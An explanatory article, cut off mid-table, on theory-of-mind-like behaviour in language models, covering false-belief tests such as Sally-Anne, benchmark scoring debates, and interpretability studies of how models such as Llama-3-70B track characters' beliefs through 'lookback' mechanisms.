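# Where theory-of-mind-like abilities in language models come from, and what this means for AI safety

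## What has to be explained: how language models answer questions about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since studied it in infants, adults and several other species. In the past few years, researchers have asked the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a short story in which a character misses an important event, many of these models correctly complete a sentence about what that character thinks or will do, although nobody programmed them with a rule for this.

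When applied to a model, "theory of mind" refers only to this behaviour, not to inner experience. The behaviour still matters for safety, because tracking someone's mistaken beliefs helps a swindler as well as a good tutor. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, credit the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner with the idea that deceiving people on purpose requires understanding that they can hold a false belief and trying to produce one.

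### The false-belief task

Wimmer and Perner also devised the standard test, in 1983. They told children aged three to nine about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The children were then asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds. Two years after the original study, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a version with dolls, in which Sally hides a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to her own box while Sally is out. The name "Sally-Anne test"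 is now often used for the whole family of stories.

The belief has to be false because, as long as Maxi is right about where the chocolate is, a child can answer correctly by reporting its location without considering what Maxi thinks. Moving the chocolate makes Maxi's belief false, so reporting the real location then gives the wrong answer.

False-belief stories alone allow another shortcut, because a child or program that always names the object's original place would pass all of them. Adding a true-belief condition rules this out. The story is the same, except that the character watches the object move, so the correct answer is the new place. Only a respondent whose answer depends on what the character saw can get both versions right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues insist on scoring both conditions for this reason. Scoring both matters even more for models, which have probably been trained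 on many stories in which Sally leaves the room and very few in which she stays and watches.

### A balanced test of 192 passages

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Trott, Jones and colleagues built a written test with these shortcuts in mind. The test has twelve stories, each in sixteen versions, and several studies from 2026 reuse it.

One of the twelve concerns a bottle of wine. David and Marta bring wine home for a party. David puts it in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge, then goes out for snacks. While he is gone Marta decides that the wine should be cold and moves it to the fridge. David comes back and wants to serve it. The sixteen versions come from four two-way choices:

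- The knowledge state: David is out when Marta moves the wine (false belief), or he watches her do it (true belief).
- The cue in the final, unfinished sentence: explicit, "David thinks the wine is in the", or implicit, "David goes to get the wine from the".
- The place that the story mentions first, garage or fridge.
- The place that the story mentions most recently, again garage or fridge.

Some details that seem incidental serve as controls. David also goes out for snacks in the true-belief version, but later, so his absence alone doesn't reveal which version it is. His drink from the fridge adds a second mention of the fridge, because every passage names each place exactly twice. A model can't do better by simply choosing the place mentioned more often or more recently.

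The model does not get to chat about its answer. The researchers feed in the passage up to the missing word and read off the probability of each place as the continuation. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, combine the two numbers into a single score, the log-odds:

log-odds = log₂( p(start) / p(end) )

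Here "start" is the original place and "end" is the new one. A score of +1 means that the model assigns the original place twice the probability of the new one, +2 means four times the probability, and a negative score means that the new place is more probable. A score counts as correct if it is above zero in a false-belief passage, or zero or below in a true-belief passage. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the scoring for four versions of the wine story.

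| Knowledge state | Final sentence | p(garage) | p(fridge) | Log-odds | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | David thinks the wine is in the | 0.48 | 0.12 | +2 | correct |
| False belief | David goes to get the wine from the | 0.15 | 0.60 | −2 | wrong |
| True belief | David thinks the wine is in the | 0.40 | 0.20 | +1 | wrong |
| True belief | David goes to get the wine from the | 0.05 | 0.80 | −4 | correct |

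The two probabilities in a row add up to less than one because the model gives some probability to other words, such as "cellar". Accuracy in this example is two out of four, the same as guessing would give. But the scores also depend on what David saw, averaging 0 in the false-belief rows and −1.5 in the true-belief rows. This shift is in the right direction, but a second, stronger influence hides it. The numbers are invented, but they imitate a real tendency for the word "thinks" to pull models towards the original place. Researchers therefore report both accuracy and sensitivity to the knowledge state, which can diverge. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports such sensitivity in 14 of 41 openly available models, and an average accuracy of only 56.4 per cent across all 41.

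To set a human baseline for the test, Trott, Jones and colleagues collected answers from 1,156 people online and kept 613, mainly after dropping those who failed simple questions about where the object had been. The remaining group got 82.7 per cent right. Including the inattentive readers, and excluding only answers that named neither place, lowers the figure to 73.1 per cent, slightly below the 74.5 per cent of GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the same study. The 82.7 per cent figure is the more sensible comparison, but "human level" on this test still means getting about one answer in six wrong.

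To check whether the models had seen the test during training, Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the public training data of the OLMo models. They found links to the archive that holds the passages but none of the passages themselves. Even if no model had seen the passages, the test would still be narrow, because all 192 derive from twelve stories with one plot. A model that is especially good at this plot can therefore look more capable than it is.

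### Inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

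Each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For the token at hand, a head computes a query vector, and for every earlier token a key vector. The better the query matches a key, the more of that earlier token's content the head brings forward. This is how the final "the" in "the wine is in the" can end up with information from "garage" many words back. After that, a feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add their output to it:

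vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including p(garage) and p(fridge). Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so the network can't use the question at the end of the story when it processes the word "garage". The information needed to answer the question must either already be in earlier vectors or be computed at the end.

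Researchers can study these vectors in two ways. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the vectors, such as whether David saw the wine move. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses particular information in its activations to produce its answer. Suppose the model favours "garage" when David is out during the move and "fridge" when he watches it. Researchers run the model on the first story, but at one token and one layer they replace the activation vector, or only a subspace of it (a small set of directions), with its value from the second. If the model uses the replaced part to represent whether David saw the move, its answer should change to "fridge", while its answers to unrelated questions, such as who moved the wine, should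 stay the same. A precise hypothesis predicts both which answers will change and which will not, and it fails if either prediction is wrong.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then uses examples of instructions and good replies, human ratings of the model's output, or tasks with answers that a program can check. Reasoning models learn in this second stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and researchers can use them to find out when an ability appeared.

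All of this requires access to the network's internal numbers, which the companies with the strongest models do not release. Most of what researchers know about mechanisms therefore comes from open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) completing short stories. Researchers mostly study the strongest models through their visible answers.

### The dispute over behaviour

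In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in recent language models. The Harvard cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman told Discover Magazine, in *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*, that "it would be a watershed moment" if the claim were true. Kosinski's tests included moved objects and misleading labels, such as "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. He argued that either the models had acquired the ability as a by-product of learning language, or the classic tests do not measure what psychologists had assumed.

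Scoring strongly affected how impressive the evidence looked. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still cites Kosinski for a score of 93 per cent by GPT-3.5 (davinci-003), level with a nine-year-old. In the version that Kosinski published in 2024, the same model solved 20 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about what six-year-olds manage. Each task in that version consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right. If errors were independent, a model that got 82 per cent of the individual stories right would solve only a fifth of the tasks, and it would need over 96 per cent to solve three quarters. The 93 per cent score therefore clearly overstated the model's ability, though the 20 per cent score doesn't prove that the model was incompetent.

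Ullman answered Kosinski within the same month by making small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so anyone looking at it can see the popcorn and the label no longer creates a false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original story but still predicted a false belief in the altered one. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. They also found that models failed on altered examples, and attributed the earlier successes to shallow rules of thumb.

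In the largest comparison with people, published the same year, James Strachan and colleagues tested GPT and Llama models against 1,907 human participants. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble with faux pas. Keller and Eisenmann relay the objection that many of the test items came from earlier publications and so were probably in the training data.

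The evidence from failures can also be disputed. In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined the errors on Ullman's stories and found that many disappeared once the text said that a person can see through a transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that the weak point was often the models' knowledge of the physical world, which they had acquired only from text. That limited conclusion seems right. Ullman showed that GPT-3.5's success was fragile, but it is less certain that the model failed because of how it handles beliefs.

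By 2025 the plain version of the task had become too easy for the leading models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini, and all four got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories. On the second-order version, which asks what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini fell short of full marks. To avoid material that might have been in the models' training data, the researchers also wrote seven new alterations in the style of Ullman's. The models did fairly well on five of these. On the other two, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on one.

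In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude labelled this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary and answered that Adu would look on the chest. According to de Haan and colleagues, anyone who pictures the room realises that the flower is in plain view. Claude may have followed a stock story instead of the facts, or this may be the same failure as in the transparent bag example. A few items are not enough to tell which, and they provide little evidence about newer models.

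### Stating a belief and acting on it

In all of these tests, the model answers questions about a character in a story it takes no part in. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only what they call literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind, which means adapting one's own actions to the other party, is usually what matters in dealing with others. In rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always plays rock, a model might predict "rock" correctly every time and still fail to play paper. Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games with very simple partners and found that literal skill could be good while functional skill was poor, and vice versa.

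Models also show related gaps when they answer questions about stories. On SimpleToM, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, leading models were nearly perfect at identifying what a character knows. GPT-4o correctly predicted what the character would do only 49.5 per cent of the time, but this rose to 93.5 per cent when it was given reminders and room to reason step by step. So the model had the information but often did not apply it unprompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, now includes a section on this gap between literal and functional skill.

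The gap between models and people has also narrowed, at least for some models in some games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in two repeated games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Models and people each played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human participants. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned clearly less under an ordinary prompt. In rock-paper-scissors, against opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human participants.

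The weaker models did much better when the prompt required them to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, which put it level with people. Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions of the employer were worse than chance. Better play does not by itself show better insight into the opponent. Sohail and colleagues therefore also fit mathematical models of strategy to the sequence of choices, to see what kind of reasoning about the opponent would produce them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and both games have fixed rules and few options, so these results are at best a hint about long negotiations or shared projects.

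### Three rival explanations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same models because it is ambiguous what it means to "have" theory of mind. The ability can be described as a mapping from what an agent does to the mental states behind it. Saying that a model has it may mean that the model's outputs match people's, or that the model gets from input to output by the same computation as people do. They give the example of multiplication, where a lookup table can return every product correctly without multiplying anything. In their reading, most of the optimists were reporting matching behaviour and most of the sceptics were disputing matching computation, so both could be right.

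Hu and colleagues add that test scores can be misleadingly high or low. Developers of closed models can keep adding published test items to the training data, which raises scores without changing the underlying computation. Deliberately tricky items require general reasoning as well as theory of mind, so a model can fail them for reasons other than a lack of theory of mind. More stories of either kind will therefore add little evidence about how models answer. Matching human computation is also only one possible standard, since a network could track beliefs reliably in a way that no human brain does. It is more useful to ask what computation the model performs. There are three candidate answers, and all of them predict that the model will say "garage" in the ordinary wine story.

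The model may have memorised story patterns. When a story describes someone leaving, an object being moved and the person returning, the text tends to name the object's original place next. If the model relies only on such patterns, its accuracy should fall sharply when a story keeps its logic but changes its form, and its errors should tend towards the usual answer, as they did with Adu's flower. Its success should also depend on how many similar stories the training data contain. An intervention inside the network that switches the answer in one story should not work on a story with a different layout.

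A less deflating possibility is that the model uses general-purpose machinery for tracking what goes with what. Any text requires a reader to do this, such as by remembering which box holds which toy or what value a variable has in a piece of code. The network might link "garage" to David in the same way that it links a colour to a car. If so, it should use the same attention heads and subspaces for questions that involve no mind, such as where the wine appears in a photograph taken before Marta moved it. Disabling them should then damage answers about both David and the photograph.

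The remaining view is that the network contains a dedicated model of minds, which represents what agents see, believe and want and uses this to predict their behaviour. This view makes the boldest predictions. A single component should serve many kinds of mental state across differently built stories, and disabling it should impair answers to questions about David's belief but not to the matched questions about the photograph. The component should also guide the language model's own moves in a game. If the model described other players' beliefs correctly but didn't act on them, that would not refute the view, since the model might hold the information and fail to use it.

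Mixtures of general and specialised machinery are possible and perhaps likely. For example, a network could use general machinery to retrieve locations and a small specialised part to select which character's belief about the location to retrieve. Small and large models may also work differently.

A complete account of the mechanism would not explain why training produced it. Interventions on a trained model show how it computes an answer. To learn why it computes the answer that way, researchers have to follow checkpoints through training, or compare models trained on text chosen to differ. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because two bodies of text might produce the same mechanism, and a small model might learn a stock phrase from the same text that leads a large model to learn something more general.

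Saying that these systems only predict the next word accurately describes the pretraining objective, but it does not help with either question. In a story about a man looking for his wine, the next word is easier to predict for a network that keeps track of what the man saw. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network learned to do this or uses a simpler method.

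## How a model works out what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far of how a model computes answers to questions about beliefs. The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and presented the latest version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In outline, the model numbers the characters, containers and contents of a short story in order of mention, and stores these numbers next to the contents. When asked a question, it uses the numbers to look up the answer.

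### Keeping Bob's bottle apart from Carla's cup

To answer a question about Bob's bottle, a model first has to keep track of which person, container and drink belong together, which researchers call binding. The links hold only within one story, so the network can't have stored them in its weights during training. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) recounts, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt concluded that the network must create them in its activations while it reads. They proposed that it gives the members of each pair a matching tag, called a binding ID. These tags lie in a small subspace that carries over from one task to another, according to the summary in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026).

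In 2024, Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui found that such tags record order, with the first pair in a text getting one value and the second pair another, whatever the words are. They called these values ordering IDs and located them with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They could change which contents a model assigned to which box by editing its vectors along those directions.

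Prakash and colleagues built on this work, which did not involve anyone's beliefs, by asking whether a model also uses ordering IDs to answer questions about what people think. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) separately investigates how binding mechanisms form during training.

### The CausalToM stories

Interchange interventions need pairs of stories that differ in exactly one respect, and natural stories rarely allow this. For example, if a story describes a flood after someone opens a gate, changing only the gate so that it stays shut leaves the flood unexplained. Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of stories built from templates that they could fill with any of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents.

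In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup, because nothing in the story suggests that he saw Carla fill it. Other versions add sentences about who can observe whom.

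Prakash and colleagues first reported that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly without these extra sentences and 99 per cent with them. In the latest version of their paper, the averages over ten runs of 100 stories each are 95.2 per cent without them and 92.3 per cent with them. In both versions, the model is right often enough for researchers to study how it succeeds.

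CausalToM is easier than the wine story in one way, because the prompt states that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or by being able to observe it. The model therefore doesn't have to supply the principle that seeing leads to knowing. CausalToM also differs in that no character is ever mistaken. Nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea. The main experiments are therefore about telling knowledge from ignorance, not about false beliefs in the strict sense.

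### Source, address, pointer and payload

A lookback is a way of fetching information from an earlier token only when a later token needs it. It has four parts:

- The source is a piece of reference information that the network creates early on, such as "second character".
- The payload is the information that the network may need later. It sits in the residual stream of some token in the story.
- The address is a copy of the source that the network places next to the payload.
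- The pointer is another copy of the source, which the network places at a later token, where it needs the payload.

Ordinary attention then does the fetching. If r(late) is the residual-stream vector of the later token and r(early) that of the token with the payload, a head computes

attention from late to early ∝ exp( (W_Q r(late)) · (W_K r(early)) / √d )

W_Q and W_K are matrices the network learned in training, and d is the dimension of the vectors they produce. The pointer shapes the query on the left of the dot, and the address shapes the key on the right. Because the pointer and address are copies of the same source, the dot product is large and the head attends strongly to the early token. The head then copies the payload forwards, as a program does when it dereferences a pointer.

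### From the question to the drink

In the restaurant story, Bob is character 1 and Carla character 2, the bottle is object 1 and the cup object 2, and beer is state 1 and coffee state 2 ("state" being the researchers' word for the contents). As the network reads, it gathers these numbers at the two drink words:

| Token | Address for the binding lookback | Its payload | Address for the answer lookback | Its payload |
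|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beer" | character 1, object 1 | state 1 | state 1 | the word "beer" |
| "coffee" | character 2, object 2 | state 2 | state 2 | the word "coffee" |

The next part of the prompt is a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. The network retrieves the ordering IDs of "Carla" and "cup" at those words in the question and moves both to the final token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". The colon now holds the pointer "character 2, object 2", which matches the address at "coffee". This step is the binding lookback, and it retrieves the number "state 2" rather than the word "coffee".

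That number is the pointer for the answer lookback. It matches the address "state 2", again stored at "coffee", but this time the payload is the word itself, so the network outputs "coffee". One lookup would have been enough in principle, so the extra step through "state 2" is a surprising prediction that experiments can test.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer is "character 1, object 2", which matches neither address. The correct answer is then "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode covers only the cases with a match, so it doesn't specify how a failed match leads to "unknown".

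### Why store an address before the question arrives?

Since information flows only forwards through the text, the network has to process "coffee" before the question is available. With ten characters and ten containers, carrying every possible answer forwards would mean carrying a hundred. Leaving each drink where it is, with an address beside it, takes less work, because the network then needs to build only one pointer, once the question has named a character and a container. Prakash and colleagues offer this kind of reasoning as an intuition for why training would produce lookbacks, but they did not test it.

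A lookback resembles an induction head, a kind of attention head that continues repeated text. If "Bob Smith" occurs early in a text and "Bob" occurs again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely. This works because the token "Smith" stores the information that "Bob" came just before it, and the new "Bob" matches because it is the same word. In a lookback, the network first has to copy the reference information to both the earlier token and the later token that looks back to it. For example, the colon after "Answer" has nothing in common with "coffee" until the network copies the numbers for Carla and the cup to the colon.

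### The swap that produces a third answer

The most convincing experiment uses two stories with the same question about Carla and the cup. In one, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, so the answer is "coffee". In the other, Carla pours tea into the cup and then Bob pours water into the bottle, so the answer is "tea".

Prakash and colleagues ran the model on the beer story but replaced the vector at the final token, one layer at a time, with the vector from the tea story. If that vector already contains the answer word, the model should output "tea". If it contains only the pointer "state 1", which refers to tea in the tea story because tea is the first drink there, the model should look up the first drink in the beer story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories' questions.

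The model did output "beer" in nearly all of 80 pairs when the replacement came between layers 34 and 52. When the replacement came at layer 56 or later, it output "tea". The answer lookback therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56. This result is hard to reconcile with a network that only carries an answer word forwards, since neither story had a word for "beer" at the final token. A stock pattern for restaurant stories would not predict such a precise change between layer ranges either.

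A different swap tested the addresses, using a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the vector at each drink word with the vector of the same word from the reversed story, which changed the words' addresses but not the words themselves. "Beer" now had the address "character 2, object 2", and the question's pointer was still that pair. As predicted, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38.

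The hypothesis also predicts that one large intervention, replacing the vectors at the character and container words, should have little effect. The pointer and the address both come from those vectors, so both copies change together and still match. When the researchers made this replacement, the answer did not reliably change. When they also held the vectors at the drink words fixed, so that the addresses kept their old values, the same replacement led the model to name the other drink in layers 20 to 34. Both results would be difficult to explain without two copies of the same information.

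Only a small part of each vector matters. To find it, the researchers searched for a set of directions that was sufficient for the swap, with a penalty for each extra direction. With W as the projection onto those directions and I as the identity matrix, the new vector was

h(new) = W h(tea story) + (I − W) h(beer story)

so everything outside the chosen directions kept its value from the beer story. Out of 8,192 dimensions, 20 were enough for the pointer of the answer lookback and 33 for its payload. The first preprint gave 9 and 30 for this lookback, and 167 for the source information of the binding lookback. The exact sizes evidently depend on the details of the search, but even 167 is only about 2 per cent of the space.

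### When one character can watch another

Suppose we add to the story that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Bob should now believe the cup contains coffee. The binding lookback alone can't produce this answer, because "character 1, object 2" still matches no address.

Prakash and colleagues propose a visibility lookback to fill the gap. The network creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can observe whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question's tokens as a pointer. When the two match, the network brings forward information about Carla, which lets it answer as if Bob knew what she knows.

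To test this, the researchers took stories in which a character can't observe the other, so that the right answer is "unknown", and replaced some of their vectors with vectors from stories in which the character can. Replacing the vectors of the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer to the name of the drink. Replacing those of the question and answer tokens had this effect only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced together. The researchers take this as a sign that, when only one set was replaced, a pointer from one story failed to match an address from the other.

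We would expect a lookback to produce the gap, but this evidence is weaker than the result with the third answer. A gap could also appear if the network copied the information to the question piece by piece over several layers, since in some layers neither place might hold enough of it. Replacing both sets of vectors would work under many hypotheses, because it changes nearly everything after the story.

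It is also unclear what the payload contains. In another experiment, the researchers prevented the second visibility sentence from attending to the first visibility sentence, to the sentence about the observed character's action, or to both. Accuracy fell and stayed low beyond layer 15, even though the characters' ordering IDs should have been in place by then. The model must therefore be moving something else from the earlier text into the second visibility sentence. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model could use to find the right drink, but they call this speculation.

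### Other models and other stories

Of the 15 models in the latest version, only three got more than 80 per cent right both with and without the visibility sentences: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Size was not decisive, since Google's Gemma-3-27b-it is larger than the Qwen model but got only 53 per cent right without the visibility sentences and 39 per cent with them. Most of the models did worse when the visibility sentences were present.

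The researchers repeated the interventions on the two other successful models, with 80 pairs per experiment, and found the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that the mechanism is a quirk of one network or one developer's training data. They replaced only whole vectors because they lacked computing power, so the finding about small subspaces has been shown only in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct again used the binding and answer lookbacks when the stories had no visibility sentences. When the stories included them, none of the three models solved the task consistently, and the researchers did not study the mechanism.

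BigToM, a benchmark that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, provides a check on less rigid stories, including ones in which a character really is mistaken. Because its stories don't allow such clean swaps, Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of the experiments. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the interventions worked at similar depths:

| Vectors replaced | Expected change | Layers in CausalToM | Layers in BigToM |
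|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | the other answer within the same story | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token | the answer from the other story | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence | the character's belief changes | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question | the character's belief changes | after 31 | after 26 |

In both sets of stories, the final token carries a pointer to the right answer, but the subspace that encodes that pointer in BigToM differs considerably from the one in CausalToM. The model may use one procedure but encode the pointer differently for different kinds of text, or it may have learned several similar procedures. Prakash and colleagues leave this open and describe the BigToM results as preliminary. At the least, a subspace found using template stories can't be relied on to locate beliefs in other kinds of text.

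### Longer lists and richer facts

CausalToM has only two characters, which makes numbering them easy. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that numbering works much less well in longer lists. This challenges the lookback paper, which Geiger also co-wrote.

Their method also makes competing hypotheses predict different words. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the text about Ann into the text about Tim. If the network retrieves by order, it should then output "jam", the second item in Tim's text. If it retrieves by the word "Ann", which they call the lexical mechanism, it should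 output "ale". If it has already prepared a direct pointer to "pie", which they call the reflexive mechanism, it should output "pie".

With 20 pairs or triples in the list, retrieval by order dominated at the beginning and the end. In the middle it explained only about 20 per cent of the behaviour of a small Gemma model, whose errors tended to fall on neighbouring items. The other two mechanisms made up for much of this. The researchers describe the score that the network gives to item i as a sum:

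score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items retrieved by order, by word and by direct pointer. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w set how much each mechanism counts. N is a bell curve that spreads the influence of order over neighbouring items and is widest in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, this formula scored 0.95 against the Gemma model's actual probabilities. Strict retrieval by order scored 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability.

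This limits how far the findings of Prakash and colleagues generalize, but doesn't contradict them. Their stories have two characters, so each is either first or last, the positions where tracking characters by order works best. In a novel or a meeting transcript with a dozen people, a model would probably rely more on names. This is still a prediction, because the two tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran on all nine models involve boxes and music rather than beliefs.

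Researchers also debate what exactly the network counts. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that the address available at the question is based on a count of facts, rather than of the people or things mentioned. In CausalToM, each new fact brings one new character, one new container and one new drink, so it is hard to tell from these stories which way the network counts. The paper also finds that the addresses are closer together in the middle of a list, which would explain why models confuse neighbouring items there.

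*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) adds that in longer texts a network must track relations as well as who goes with what. For example, Carla might believe the cup contains coffee, wish it contained tea, and have promised someone water. An address made only of "Carla" and "cup" would match all three drinks. The published account of the binding lookback does not include the relation, and CausalToM never requires it.

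### Objects that change and beliefs that go out of date

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) comes closer to the classic false-belief task than CausalToM does. In its stories, Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. If Carol sees only Anna, she should still think the cup is blue.

Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer in 99 per cent of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter version and 99.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. The order in which the painters acted varied independently, so a model couldn't succeed by always naming the last colour. When the text stated Anna's belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what almost never changed the answer. Steele and colleagues conclude that a stated belief needs no lookback, and that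 stated and inferred beliefs end up in the same "value slot", where a separate "router" selects between them.

This result, from models a tenth the size of Llama-3-70B, supports the view that models use descriptions of what characters saw to work out what those characters believe. Steele and colleagues showed the dependence by changing the text and did not locate the computation inside the network, so their result does not replicate the visibility lookback.

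Models may also use a separate mechanism to update what an object contains. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined Gemma models on texts in which someone removes an object from a box. The removal made the model less likely to name that object, but it also affected objects in unrelated boxes, which suggests that the model partly uses position to undo the binding between an object and its box. This effect of position largely disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples. The same model may therefore use different mechanisms under different prompts, so findings from CausalToM, whose prompts have an unusual format with six written rules, may not hold for other prompts.

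All these stories about beliefs also state directly who can see what. In the wine story, by contrast, David goes out for snacks, and the reader has to infer that he can't see what happens in the kitchen. None of the interventions shows how a network infers what someone missed from the fact that they were absent. That inference may be the harder part in everyday situations.

### Stories that the model gets wrong

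Before running their interventions, Prakash and colleagues removed every story that the model answered incorrectly. This is reasonable for studying how correct answers arise, but it means the lookback account doesn't explain errors. A mistake might come from a wrong number, a failed match or a different procedure.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports the errors that two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, made on harder questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Anna thinks that Ben thinks the key is. When the questions involved two people, most wrong answers gave Ben's own belief instead of what Anna thinks he believes. With four levels of belief, 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question.

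The researchers then blocked the model's attention to one paragraph of the story at a time. When the model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the relevant event reduced the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. When the model had answered the shorter question instead, blocking the paragraph relevant to that question had the largest effect in 81 per cent of cases for Gemma and 90 per cent for Qwen3. In these errors, the model used an event from the story that belonged to the wrong person's perspective. This fits a lookup with the wrong pointer, although blocking whole paragraphs can't show whether ordering IDs are involved.

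If models struggle mainly with choosing the perspective, they should do better when they don't have to choose it. In one setup, the model only recorded what each character had witnessed, and a separate solver worked through the chain of beliefs step by step. On questions designed to resist shortcuts, accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to 58 per cent for Gemma and 31 per cent for Qwen3. Many answers were still wrong, presumably because the models also made mistakes when recording who had witnessed what.

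## How a model keeps a character's belief apart from the facts

A model can choose between a character's perspective and the facts only if its activations distinguish the two. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to test whether they do. Their stories came from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers then added a statement about the pitcher and labelled both whether it was true and whether Noor would agree with it.

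| Does Noor see the swap? | The statement says the pitcher contains | True? | Would Noor agree? |
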